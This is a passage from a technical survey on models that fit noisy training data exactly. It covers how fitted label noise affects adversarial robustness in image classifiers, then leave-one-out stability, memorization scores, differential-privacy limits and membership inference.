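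Bombari and colleagues found the opposite for certain networks in the neural tangent kernel regime. If the activation is even (it gives the same output for x and −x) and k is at least of order n, the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor. These networks become robust once p is somewhat larger than nd, which is close to the minimum the law requires. This is compatible with Hao and Zhang's theorem that the adversarial risk of tangent-kernel fits diverges, because their theorem assumes far more than d² neurons, whereas Bombari and colleagues assume at most about d.

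#### The linear case

The common reading of the law is most clearly wrong for linear regression. A linear model has one parameter per input dimension, so p = d and nd/p is always n. Adding parameters also adds input dimensions, so it never brings the model closer to the nd parameters that a smooth fit requires.

If all input directions have equal variance and the inputs have length about 1, the total variance is V = 1. When d is much larger than n, fitting the noise then adds about nσ²/V = nσ² to the squared length of the coefficient vector, as in the earlier calculation. The slope is therefore about σ√n, which matches the law's rate. The table compares this fit with the other models for labels that are pure noise with σ = 1, and omits constants and logarithms. For random features and the tangent kernel, the last column gives the sensitivity at a typical new input.

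| Model | Parameters | Lower bound from the law | Steepness of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm linear fit, equal variances | d | √n | √n |
| Random features with tanh | k | √(nd/k) | at least n^(1/6), however large k is |
| Tangent kernel with an even activation | 2kd | √(n/k) | at most √(n/k) |
| One bump per training point | n(d + 1) | constant | constant |

The law is much weaker for the unequal variances that make linear overfitting benign. A Gaussian distribution satisfies isoperimetry with c equal to d times its largest variance. In the worked example with 1,000 training examples, one direction has variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions share a total variance of 10, so c is about 100,000. Dividing the law's rate by √c gives σ√(n/p), which is about 0.03 before multiplying by the law's small constant, while the actual slope is about 3.3.

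The strong direction causes this gap. A smooth function can vary greatly along it, so the law does not rule out a gentle function that fits the noise there. The linear fit has only one coefficient for that direction and has to fit almost all the noise along the weak ones. The adversarial risk in Hao and Zhang's result therefore diverges because of the shape of the data and the rigidity of linear functions, and counting parameters would not have predicted it.

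## Label noise and adversarial error in trained neural networks

The theorems so far either cover every exact fit but require sample sizes that image data never reach, or cover only simplified models such as linear fits and networks with fixed random features. Experiments therefore provide most of the evidence on whether an ordinary trained network becomes fragile when it fits wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues ran what seem to be the first controlled tests. They corrupted a chosen share of the training labels, trained networks on the corrupted data, and then attacked those networks.

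Their attack, projected gradient descent, changes an input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's loss, while keeping every pixel within r of its original value. The attack can miss harmful changes, so the adversarial error it measures is a lower bound on the true adversarial risk.

### A task built from two images

The simplest task uses only two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. Each example is a copy of one of them with independent Gaussian noise added to every pixel. Sanyal and colleagues drew 4,000 training examples, flipped a fraction η of the labels, and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. The adversary could change each pixel by up to 64/255, about a quarter of the range from black to white.

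With a pixel variance of 0.1, the copies were so alike that the network could not fit the flipped labels, and both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. With a variance of 0.5, the network fitted every label. Its test error then rose with η, and its adversarial error rose more.

At the intermediate variance of 0.3, when few labels were flipped, the network did not fit them and made no errors on new inputs, even under attack. At higher noise rates it began to fit them, and its training error fell below η. Its test error stayed very low, but its adversarial error rose rapidly. Flipped labels therefore did no visible harm in this task until the network fitted them.

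Sanyal and colleagues also projected the activations just before the network's last layer onto two dimensions. Most of the successfully attacked inputs landed close to mislabelled training points. For example, zeros that the adversary had made the network classify as ones lay next to training zeros labelled 1. After 20 training iterations, the network had fitted the clean labels but not the flipped ones, and far fewer attacks succeeded than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted all the labels.

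Unlike in the earlier argument, the adversary here cannot move an input onto a mislabelled point. At a variance of 0.3, two copies of the same image are about 22 apart in Euclidean distance, and he can move an input by at most about 7. The attacked inputs are close to the mislabelled points only in the network's internal representation. In pixel space, the network has extended the wrong class far beyond the mislabelled points it had to fit, much as the nearest-neighbour rule does on the sphere.

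### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues repeated the test on all of MNIST with a small convolutional network, and on CIFAR-10 with three standard architectures (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19). This time they assigned random labels to a share of the training images, so about nine in ten of those labels were wrong. On both datasets, adversarial error rose sharply as that share grew, while test error rose much more slowly.

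With a noise rate of 0.1, an attack that changed each pixel by only about one step on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file raised DenseNet121's error to 80%.

The general theorem for interpolating classifiers cannot explain this extra harm, because it applies only to datasets vastly larger than these. Some exact fits are robust at realistic sample sizes, at least when the data are evenly spread, so the extra harm probably comes from the networks' inductive bias.

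### How an inductive bias can spread a wrong label

Paleka and Sanyal built a small example to show how much inductive bias can matter. All training and test inputs lie on a line segment in a plane, with class 0 on the left half, class 1 on the right and a gap between them. The adversary can also push inputs off the line.

One class of models ignores the second coordinate and can change its prediction at a single point. To fit a training example whose label was flipped from 0 to 1, such a model outputs 1 only at that point. An adversary can exploit this only by moving an input along the line onto the point, so the flip makes only inputs within r of it vulnerable.

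Models in the other class can output 1 on the left half only within a T-shaped region. The stem of the T is infinitely thin and touches the line at the mislabelled point, while its wide head lies less than r above the line. An upward perturbation smaller than r is therefore enough to make any input under the head misclassified. On the left half of the line itself, the two kinds of model make identical predictions on almost every input, so they have the same test error there.

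Suppose the line has length 1, r = 0.01, and the training set has 50 examples with η = 0.1. On average, about 10% of the class-0 inputs are vulnerable under the first kind of model, and about 60% are vulnerable under a model with T heads 0.2 wide.

Paleka and Sanyal prove that with about 1/η training examples, every exact fit of the second kind has an adversarial risk above some constant, whereas some exact fit of the first kind has a risk of at most order r. However, the bound in their proof is proportional to the width of the heads relative to the line. The theorem assumes a harmful bias and does not show whether real networks have one.

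One small experiment used 50 points in three dimensions, where the first coordinate determines the class and the third hardly varies. After 10% of the labels were flipped, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons was trained until it fitted every label. Moving a point by 0.04 along the third coordinate changed the predicted class almost everywhere, while moves of the same size along the other two coordinates changed it only near the mislabelled points. The pattern was the same in three independent runs.

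This resembles the minimum-norm linear fit, which absorbs noise through large coefficients along directions where inputs barely vary. The network's output also seems to have become steep in a direction where the data barely vary, and an adversary can push inputs that way. But with 50 points and one tiny network, the experiment illustrates this effect more than it tests it.

Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that a polynomial number of noisy examples is enough to make networks with one hidden layer fragile. A proof would turn the illustration into a theorem, but none seems to have appeared. Bombari and colleagues' random-features theorem comes fairly close, since it shows that fitting noise makes a model sensitive at typical inputs however many neurons it has. But it covers only the minimum-norm fit with fixed features, while the conjecture covers every exact fit a network can produce.

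Paleka and Sanyal also cite a similar result by Dohmatob for a large class of networks, in a setting where even the best possible classifier errs at a constant rate. Less is known about newer architectures. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes robustness guarantees as an open problem for general transformers, the architecture behind most current large models.

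### Human labelling errors

These experiments assign wrong labels at random, which is not how human annotators make mistakes. To see whether this matters, Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks to interpolation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used the original labels, labels that Wei and colleagues had collected from human annotators, and labels with uniformly random errors at the annotators' error rate. About 9% of the human labels were wrong for CIFAR-10 and about 40% for CIFAR-100.

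On both datasets, the networks that fitted uniform noise were easier to attack than those that fitted human errors. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. The number of wrong labels a network has fitted is therefore not enough to predict how robust it will be.

#### Errors on rare inputs

Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to where the label errors fall. Many datasets have a long tail, a large number of rare input types that together make up much of the data. A wrong label on a rare type has few other inputs near it, so it exposes few of them to adversarial attack.

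In a numerical version of their example, half of all inputs belong to 10 common types and half to 100,000 rare types. Each type fills its own interval of length 1/2 on a line, with gaps of 1/2 between intervals. The true class is 0 everywhere, and r = 0.1. With 10,000 training examples, each common type has about 500, and most rare types have none. The table compares two ways of flipping about 1,000 labels.

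| Where the errors fall | Flips on common types | Flips on rare types | Inputs within r of a flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, at a rate of 10% | 500 | 500 | about 50% |
| Only on rare types, at a rate of 20% | 0 | 1,000 | at most 0.2% |

In the first row, each common interval contains about 50 flipped labels spaced roughly 0.01 apart, so an adversary can reach one from any input in the interval. Each flipped label on a rare type exposes at most 40% of an interval that contains one in every 200,000 inputs.

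The second row is the adversarial risk of a classifier that outputs the wrong class only at the flipped points. A network that spreads wrong labels, as the T-shaped models do, could be much more fragile. The protection also depends on the sample size. With 10 million examples, each rare type would have about ten flipped labels, and errors confined to rare types would leave nearly half of all inputs exposed.

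Memorization scores give some evidence that annotators make most of their mistakes in the tail. An example's score is how much more likely a model is to predict its label when the example was in the training set than when it was left out, so a high score suggests an image unlike the rest of its class. Paleka and Sanyal found that the CIFAR-10 images annotators mislabelled had higher scores than average.

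#### Errors that networks share

Some human errors may also be harmless because networks can learn them without memorizing them. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compares human errors on CIFAR-10 with synthetic errors that depend only on an image's class. It estimates memorization by training 1,500 ResNet34 networks, each without a random 30% of a selected group of images. The networks learned more of the human errors than of the synthetic errors without memorizing them.

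If a network predicts an annotator's wrong label without having trained on it, it is presumably making the same mistake as the annotator, perhaps because a blurred cat looks like a dog. Fitting such a label hardly changes the network, so it should add little fragility, though the network still misclassifies similar images. This account and the long-tail account probably apply to different images. Paleka and Sanyal's comparison cannot separate the two accounts, because human errors differ from uniform ones both in which images are mislabeled and in which wrong classes they are given.

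#### Random labels on easy and hard images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, varied only which images had noisy labels. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then gave random labels to either the 5,000 easiest or the 5,000 hardest images, a tenth of the training set, and used adversarial training.

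Accuracy under attack declined steadily during training when the easiest images were given random labels, but it was about the same as with the original labels when the hardest images were. Since the wrong labels were random in both cases, the difference must come from which images received them. This fits the long-tail account if hard images are mostly rare ones, although an adversarially trained network may treat wrong labels differently from an ordinary one.

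Lee and colleagues explain the result differently. In their model, a hard image has no features that both indicate its class and withstand attack. A network can fit it only through features that an adversary can manipulate or through details specific to that image. The network relies on fragile features whether the label is right or wrong, so corrupting the label makes little further difference. If this explanation is correct, the hard images reduced robustness even with their original labels.

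The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes work on adversarial training in which memorizing atypical images hardly helped robustness, and memorizing those that resembled another class damaged it. This may be because fitting such an image has the same effect as fitting a mislabelled one. If a photograph of a cat lies among photographs of dogs, a network that fits its correct label becomes easier to fool on the nearby dogs, just as it would if it fitted a dog mislabelled as a cat.

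### Fragility without wrong labels

Networks trained on clean labels are fragile too. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in the original training sets of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but these mistakes probably explain little of the fragility if a 9% rate of human errors barely makes a CIFAR-10 network less robust. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that removing wrong labels would not be enough to make networks robust.

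Hard images with correct labels also seem to cause adversarial error. When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images before adversarial training, accuracy under attack rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, even though the training set was a fifth smaller. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered accuracy under attack to 49.7%. A few of the hardest images may be mislabelled, but it is unlikely that most are.

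They also trained networks on the 10,000 hardest images alone. Ordinary training reached 77.6% accuracy, compared with 78.5% with the 10,000 easiest. After adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 39.6% with the easiest images but only 8.7% with the hardest, below the 10% expected from guessing. The hard images evidently contain patterns that predict the class well on ordinary photographs but fail under attack. Still, leaving them out improved accuracy under attack by only about 1.6 percentage points, so they account for a small part of the problem.

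Sanyal and colleagues put more weight on what networks learn to represent. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 broader groups. They trained one ResNet50 directly on the groups and another on the 100 classes, then added up the second network's scores within each group to predict the group. The second network had a lower adversarial error at every attack size they tried. They found a similar benefit on a set of about 77,000 ImageNet photographs with 60 classes in 10 groups. Coarse labels are correct, but they do less to make a network learn the features that distinguish one kind of animal from another, and those features apparently make it more robust.

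Networks may also draw boundaries that are too simple. Sanyal and colleagues trained three ReLU networks of different sizes on a two-dimensional task with separate clusters of points, and compared their boundaries with those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The networks' boundaries were much simpler and ran closer to the data, so a small change to a point could move it across a boundary. With clean labels, the nearest-neighbour rule was therefore more robust than the trained networks. In the running example, the nearest-neighbour rule is weak only because it reproduces wrong labels, whereas a network can be fragile for several reasons.

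Random label noise therefore causes some adversarial error in networks, since adding it raises the error, but it is not the main cause in networks trained on well-labelled data. How much of a deployed network's fragility comes from fitted noise would depend on how many of its training labels are wrong and whether the mislabelled inputs are common ones, and usually neither is known.

### Few experiments on newer models

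The basic test is to vary the noise rate in ordinary training and then measure error under attack. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated it on a large or recent model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) states that memorizing mislabelled examples reduces adversarial robustness, but it cites earlier experiments for this. *rSDNet* (2026) proposes a training method meant to withstand both wrong labels and attacks, and compares several training losses at noise rates up to 50%. The comparison helps in choosing a loss, but it doesn't measure how much robustness a network loses by fitting the noise exactly.

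A related experiment at a larger scale varies memorization instead of label noise. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) gave every ImageNet training image a second, random label. An extra output layer was added to a vision transformer, and only that layer was trained to predict the random labels. By the end of training, the layer predicted about 70% of them correctly, so the network's features must have identified many images individually.

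Becker and colleagues penalized the network for features that made memorization possible. The penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, with a different network, the same penalty lowered test accuracy, so memorizing less does not always improve accuracy on new inputs. Neither result shows whether the penalty made the networks harder to attack.

The pattern seen on small datasets may also not hold on larger ones. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. On a dataset as large as ImageNet, fitting the training labels exactly may cause errors even on unaltered inputs, and ordinary testing would then reveal at least part of the harm.

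## How much one training example changes an exact fit

Privacy, unlike robustness, depends on how much a prediction changes when someone removes one training example and retrains the model. For any model that fits its training data exactly, part of that change follows from the definition of interpolation.

### The leave-one-out change

Let f̂ be the predictor that an algorithm learns from all n examples, and f̂₋ᵢ the one it learns without example i. The leave-one-out change at an input x is f̂(x) − f̂₋ᵢ(x). At x = xᵢ, this is the example's effect on its own prediction, which can differ by orders of magnitude from its effect on predictions at other inputs. The effect at xᵢ matters more for privacy, because someone who already holds a record can query the model at that record.

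In regression, an interpolator returns yᵢ at xᵢ, so the change there is yᵢ − f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ). This is the leave-one-out error, the whole error that f̂₋ᵢ makes on an example outside its training set. Because f̂₋ᵢ does not depend on the label error ξᵢ, the mean square splits into two parts:

E(yᵢ − f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ))² = σ² + E(f⋆(xᵢ) − f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ))² ≥ σ².

The second part is the excess standard risk with n − 1 examples. Under benign overfitting, it goes to zero as n grows, but σ² stays the same. Removing a training point therefore changes even an ideal exact fit's prediction at that point by about ξᵢ.

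In *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution*, Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020) study a closely related quantity, the expected rise in the loss on example i when training omits it. An interpolator has zero loss on its training examples, so the rise equals the squared leave-one-out error. They prove that, among exact kernel fits, the minimum-norm fit minimizes an upper bound on this rise. With noisy labels, no exact fit can bring the rise itself below the noise variance σ².

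This also explains why *Deep learning* says that stability arguments "appear to be inapplicable in the interpolation regime". Such arguments show that training error and test error are close because no single example has much effect on the model, but when a model fits noisy data exactly, every example matters to the prediction at its own location.

### Leverage in ridge regression

A ridge penalty reduces the move by a factor that we can calculate. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives a short derivation, which he credits to Golub and colleagues:

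1. Take the ridge fit without example i, and call its prediction at xᵢ y*.
2. Put example i back, but with y* in place of its label. The fit already passes through this point, so the new example adds no loss and the fit stays the same.
3. Ridge predictions are linear in the labels. Let hᵢ be the weight of example i's label in the prediction at xᵢ. Changing that label from y* to yᵢ then moves the prediction by hᵢ(yᵢ − y*).

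The change in the prediction at xᵢ is therefore the leave-one-out error times the example's leverage hᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of XXᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹. The leverage is below 1 for every penalty λ > 0. When d > n and no training input is a linear combination of the others, the leverage rises to 1 as λ goes to zero, and the change approaches the full leave-one-out error, as it is for the interpolator.

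In the worked example with 1,000 training examples and σ² = 0.1, the exact fit's typical leave-one-out error is about 0.32, and removing a training example changes the prediction at that example by the full error. With the ridge penalty of 0.09, the leave-one-out error is slightly larger, at about 0.33, but the leverage is only about 0.1, so the prediction changes by about 0.03.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives a formula for these leave-one-out errors that doesn't require retraining the model n times. With K = XXᵀ, the i-th error of the minimum-norm fit is the i-th entry of K⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹. The formula doesn't use the training residuals, which carry no information because they are all zero in an exact fit.

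### Effects on other inputs

Let eᵢ be the leave-one-out error and tᵢ the part of xᵢ perpendicular to all the other training inputs. Adding example i changes the minimum-norm coefficients by eᵢtᵢ/‖tᵢ‖², because this is the shortest correction that fits the new label without disturbing the others. At a new input x, the prediction changes by

eᵢ (x·tᵢ)/‖tᵢ‖².

In the worked example, tᵢ lies almost entirely in the 100,000 weak directions and has a squared length of about 10. A new input is nearly perpendicular to tᵢ, so the fit typically changes there by about 0.3% of eᵢ, or 0.001, which is some 300 times less than at xᵢ. The squares of 1,000 such changes add up to about 0.001, which is the excess standard risk that fitting the noise caused.

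Under the nearest-neighbour rule, removing one of 10,000 training points can change predictions only for inputs closer to that point than to any other training point. These make up 0.01% of new inputs on average, and the prediction for each changes only if its next-nearest training point has a different label.

In Nikolaou's test task, the labels contain 0.595 bits of noise per example, so an exact fit to 4,096 of them stores about 2,400 bits of noise. When the whole training set is redrawn, the uncertainty about a prediction at a new input is 0.007 bits for the rule that memorizes and votes and 0.642 bits for one nearest neighbour. Redrawing the whole set is a larger change than removing one example, but the comparison confirms that the effect on other inputs can almost vanish while the stored noise stays the same.

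Katende (2026) argues in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* that some accurate interpolators must change noticeably when one example changes. The proof sketch relies on directions that hardly affect the average error, as in the calculation above. With noisy labels, the same conclusion follows more directly if change is measured by its largest value over all inputs, because that value is at least as large as the change at xᵢ.

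### The memorization score

For classifiers, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorization score of example i as

P(f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ) − P(f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ),

where the probabilities are over the algorithm's own randomness, such as a network's starting values. An interpolator makes the first term 1, so the score is the probability that a model trained without the example gets its label wrong.

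The nearest-neighbour rule is deterministic, so each score on a given dataset is 0 or 1. The score is 1 when the next-nearest training point has a different label. If we average over the noise in that neighbour's label, with η = 0.1, an example with a flipped label scores 0.9, because its neighbour is correctly labelled with probability 0.9, and an example with a correct label scores 0.1.

The average score over all examples is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, the same as the rule's error on fresh noisy labels. Feldman shows that the average score equals the expected error on new examples minus the training error, which is zero for an interpolator. The error on new noisy labels is at least η, so an interpolator's average score is also at least η.

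A more accurate rule has a lower average score, but more of the total comes from mislabelled examples. Under the amended five-neighbour rule, an example with a flipped label scores about 0.99 and one with a correct label about 0.01, for an average of 0.107. The mislabelled examples stand out more than under the plain nearest-neighbour rule because a good predictor trained without them would almost never reproduce their labels.

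#### Scores in trained networks

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) treats the score as a special case of influence, which is how much adding example i to the training set changes the probability of a correct prediction on any chosen example. Computing influence directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet. For each example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

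About 32% of ImageNet training images had a score of at least 0.3. Strong effects on other images were much rarer. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a training image with a score of at least 0.25 raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs, involving 2.9% of the test images, and most of those test images depended on a single training image. This search would miss many small effects. Feldman and Zhang also looked only for helpful effects, because they wanted evidence that memorizing rare examples can improve accuracy.

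Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needed less computation. They trained the network's lower layers once on all the data and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This method completely failed to detect memorized examples, apparently because the lower layers already contained information about the examples left out when retraining the last layer.

A score also depends on the rest of the training set. A flipped label in the nearest-neighbour example scores 0 if the next-nearest label is flipped too, and deleting that next-nearest point can raise the score to 1. An example that looks safe in one dataset may therefore be unsafe in another, which is why the standard formal guarantee covers all datasets.

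### Differential privacy and exact fitting

A randomized training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and every set O of possible trained models,

P(the model trained on S is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(the model trained on S′ is in O) + δ.

At ε = 0.1, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.1, and at ε = 1 by at most about 2.7. δ allows for rare failures. The guarantee means little unless δ is far below 1/n, because an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses a version in which one person's data is added or removed. Changing an example is the same as removing one and adding another, so the two versions differ by at most a factor of two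 in ε when δ = 0.

An algorithm that always interpolates can satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy only with δ = 1, which gives no protection because every algorithm satisfies the definition at that value. Let S and S′ be identical except that the label of xᵢ is 0 in S and 1 in S′, and let O be the set of models that predict 0 at xᵢ. An interpolating algorithm returns a model in O with probability 1 when trained on S and probability 0 when trained on S′. The definition then requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ must be 1.

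The proof uses only the prediction at one point, so it also rules out weaker forms of privacy. For example, an exact fit violates a guarantee Feldman considers that protects only the labels, and only when the algorithm releases a single prediction. In regression, fitting each label to within a tolerance τ still violates privacy if two possible labels differ by more than 2τ.

Fitting almost every label is also incompatible with strong privacy. If the algorithm fits each label with probability at least 1 − α on every dataset, then 1 − α ≤ e^ε α + δ, so α is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). With ε = 1 and δ = 0, α is at least about 27%.

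Ordinary ridge regression is not differentially private either, because it is deterministic and changing one label changes its coefficients. Adding noise to those coefficients can make it private, but adding noise to an exact fit can do so only if the result no longer fits the training data exactly.

### How many random labels a private model can fit

Suppose every training label is an independent fair coin flip, so that a model can match labels only by memorizing them or by luck. Hold the other examples fixed, and let P₁ and P₀ be the probabilities that the trained model predicts class 1 at xᵢ when the label there is 1 and when it is 0. The probability of fitting the label is

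F = ½(P₁ + 1 − P₀).

Differential privacy gives two inequalities, one for each class:

- P₁ ≤ e^ε P₀ + δ
- 1 − P₀ ≤ e^ε (1 − P₁) + δ

Their left sides add up to 2F and their right sides to e^ε(2 − 2F) + 2δ. Solving for F gives

F ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

The same bound holds for every example, so it also limits the expected share of training labels that the model fits. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the limit is 73%, compared with 50% by chance.

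Steinke and colleagues prove that the share rarely exceeds this limit by much. When δ = 0, the number of correctly guessed bits is no more likely to exceed any given value than the number of heads in n flips of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For 10,000 random labels at ε = 1, a private model therefore has at most a 1% chance of fitting more than 74.7% of them.

A simple procedure reaches the limit by keeping each label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), flipping it otherwise, and then interpolating the altered labels. The result fits 73% of the original labels at ε = 1 and is differentially private with respect to the labels, though not the inputs. Exact fitting is therefore compatible with label privacy if the algorithm fits randomized labels instead of the recorded ones.

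The limit on the fraction of random labels a private model can fit is much lower with more classes. Feldman's version of the bound is e^ε/k + δ for k equally likely classes. At ε = 1, the bound exceeds 1 for two classes and so rules nothing out, but for 100 classes a private model can fit at most 2.7% of random labels.

#### Labels that are mostly right

When only a tenth of the labels are wrong, as in the running example, differential privacy limits the fitting of noise more directly. Suppose two datasets differ only in the label of xᵢ, which is right in the first and wrong in the second. The probability of predicting the wrong class at xᵢ after training on the second dataset is at most e^ε times the probability after training on the first, plus δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a model that fits half of the wrong labels must therefore fail to fit at least 18% of the right ones.

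When right labels are nine times as common as wrong ones, fitting the wrong labels raises training accuracy only if e^ε exceeds 9, or ε exceeds about 2.2. At ε = 1, the best possible training accuracy is therefore 90%, which a model achieves by predicting the true class everywhere. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) gives a general bound for guessing bits that are not evenly split. That bound would allow 96% here, so the direct calculation is tighter.

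### The exact limit on memorization

Differential privacy limits the memorization score in the same way, and successive papers have tightened the limit. Feldman's bound is e^ε − 1 + δ, which exceeds 1 at ε = 1 and so says nothing. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves a limit of 1 − e^(−ε) for δ = 0, or 0.63 at ε = 1. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that the exact limit is

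δ + (1 − δ) tanh(ε/2),

which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and δ = 0. They also construct a private algorithm that reaches it, so nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions. Their result covers the leave-one-out score when the guarantee applies to adding or removing an example, and a similar score when it applies to replacing one.

This limit and the bound on random labels are two forms of the same result. If a model predicts yᵢ with probability F when the label is yᵢ and with probability 1 − F when the label is the opposite, the two probabilities differ by 2F − 1. Substituting the largest possible F gives exactly the formula of Che and colleagues. The table shows both limits for δ = 0.

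| ε | Largest expected share of random binary labels fitted | Largest memorization score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 |

At ε = 8 the guarantee barely restricts memorization. A model could fit all but about three of 10,000 random labels without violating it.

Duplicates weaken the protection further. If a record appears twice in the training set, the limit at ε = 1 rises from 0.46 to 0.63. Che and colleagues derive the 0.63 limit exactly and show that the usual method, which doubles ε, gives a looser limit of 0.76.

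### What a missing guarantee implies

The conflict between interpolation and differential privacy does not by itself show that an exact fit reveals anything about its training data. If the running example had no label noise, nearly every training point away from the class borders would have the same label as its next-nearest neighbour, and so a memorization score of 0. The nearest-neighbour rule would still fail to satisfy differential privacy with any δ below 1, because it would fit a wrong label if someone inserted one. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) stresses that the guarantee is worst-case and has to hold for any dataset.

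Measured leakage can be far below what a guarantee permits. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) compares two private training methods by training models on datasets that differ in a single label and then trying to guess that label. The attack's estimate of ε was within about a factor of two of the proven limit for one method and up to a thousand times smaller than the limit for the other. The method with the stronger proven guarantee was more vulnerable in these tests.

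Che and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned a language model with 410 million parameters on text containing planted secrets. With differentially private training, the measured memorization never exceeded 0.006, even where the limit was close to 1. Without a privacy guarantee, a secret that occurred once scored only 0.007, while one that occurred eight times scored 0.55. The low score for single secrets means the model had not fitted them closely, so this result does not carry over to interpolators.

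*On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) points out that a low measured score for one model does not make its training algorithm private. A score of 0.3, like those of many ImageNet images, could come from an algorithm with an ε as small as 0.62 or from one with no privacy guarantee at all.

With an exact fit to noisy labels, however, the leak occurs on the data the algorithm actually received, not just on a hypothetical dataset. The average memorization score on that data is at least η, and in regression the mean squared change in the fit at a training point is at least σ². Benign overfitting can make a training example's effect on other inputs negligible, but it cannot reduce its effect at the training point below these bounds.

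#### Memorized examples that are hard to recover

A high memorization score also does not mean that an outsider can recover the record. Che and colleagues define extraction as recovering an unknown part of a training record by querying the model. If the best guess without the model succeeds with probability κ, differential privacy with δ = 0 limits the probability of extraction to at most e^ε κ. For one guess at a random four-digit code, that is about 0.03% at ε = 1. The limit is much weaker for predictable secrets. In one test at ε = 1, four guesses recovered such a secret 41% of the time, compared with about 36% expected without the model.

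Without differential privacy, neither quantity controls the other. Che and colleagues trained language models to give a secret text only after an unrelated trigger phrase. The trigger recovered the secret in at least 98% of attempts, but the beginning of the secret's own document never did. In another test, they hid the secret among 256 almost equally likely continuations. The model had clearly memorized the secret, with a memorization score of 0.18, but 16 guesses per trial recovered it in only one of 16 trials.

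The amended five-neighbour rule is an extreme case of memorization without easy recovery. A flipped label has a memorization score of about 0.99, but the rule is certain to return it at only one exact input. At nearby inputs, the label is one vote in five and seldom changes the outcome. Someone who does not already have the record is very unlikely to find that input by querying.

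## Membership inference against models that fit their training data

A memorized record may be hard to find by querying the model at random, but an attacker who already has the record only needs to check whether it was in the training set. This check can work only if the model behaves differently on its training examples than on other examples, and fitting noisy labels exactly guarantees such a difference.

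### The gap between test error and training error

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attacker's success through a game. We train a model on n examples, then give the attacker either a random training example or a fresh example from the same distribution, with equal probability. The attacker can query the model and has to guess which kind of example he was given. His membership advantage is the rate at which he correctly flags members minus the rate at which he wrongly flags non-members. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect identification. Without the model he would have no advantage, because training examples and fresh ones have the same distribution.

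The simplest test flags an example as a member if the model predicts its label. It flags members at a rate of 1 minus the training error and non-members at a rate of 1 minus the test error, so

membership advantage = test error − training error.

The test error here counts mismatches with fresh noisy labels, so it is at least η even for the best possible classifier. An interpolator has zero training error, so the advantage against it is at least η, whatever the model, training method or sample size. This advantage also equals the average memorization score.

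In the running example, where η = 0.1, the test flags every member of the nearest-neighbour rule's training set and 82% of non-members, for an advantage of 0.18. Flags on correctly labelled records are weak evidence of membership, because the rule would have predicted 90% of those labels without training on the records. Like the memorization score, the advantage is 0.9 on flipped labels and 0.1 on correct ones, so the mislabelled tenth of the records accounts for half of the total advantage.

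Yeom and colleagues tried a related test on convolutional networks. It queries the model once and compares the example's loss with the average training loss. The test found over 99% of members, and its precision corresponds to an advantage of about 0.85 on CIFAR-100, 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on MNIST. Networks of this kind have almost no generalization gap on MNIST.

### Continuous labels

In regression with continuous noise, a model that fits its training data exactly reproduces every training label, but its prediction almost never equals a new label exactly. An attacker who knows the label can therefore identify members perfectly by checking whether it equals the prediction, however small σ² is. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) calls membership inference trivial in this case. Rounding labels and predictions to two decimal places helps little, since in the worked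 linear example a non-member's label then matches the prediction only about 1.3% of the time.

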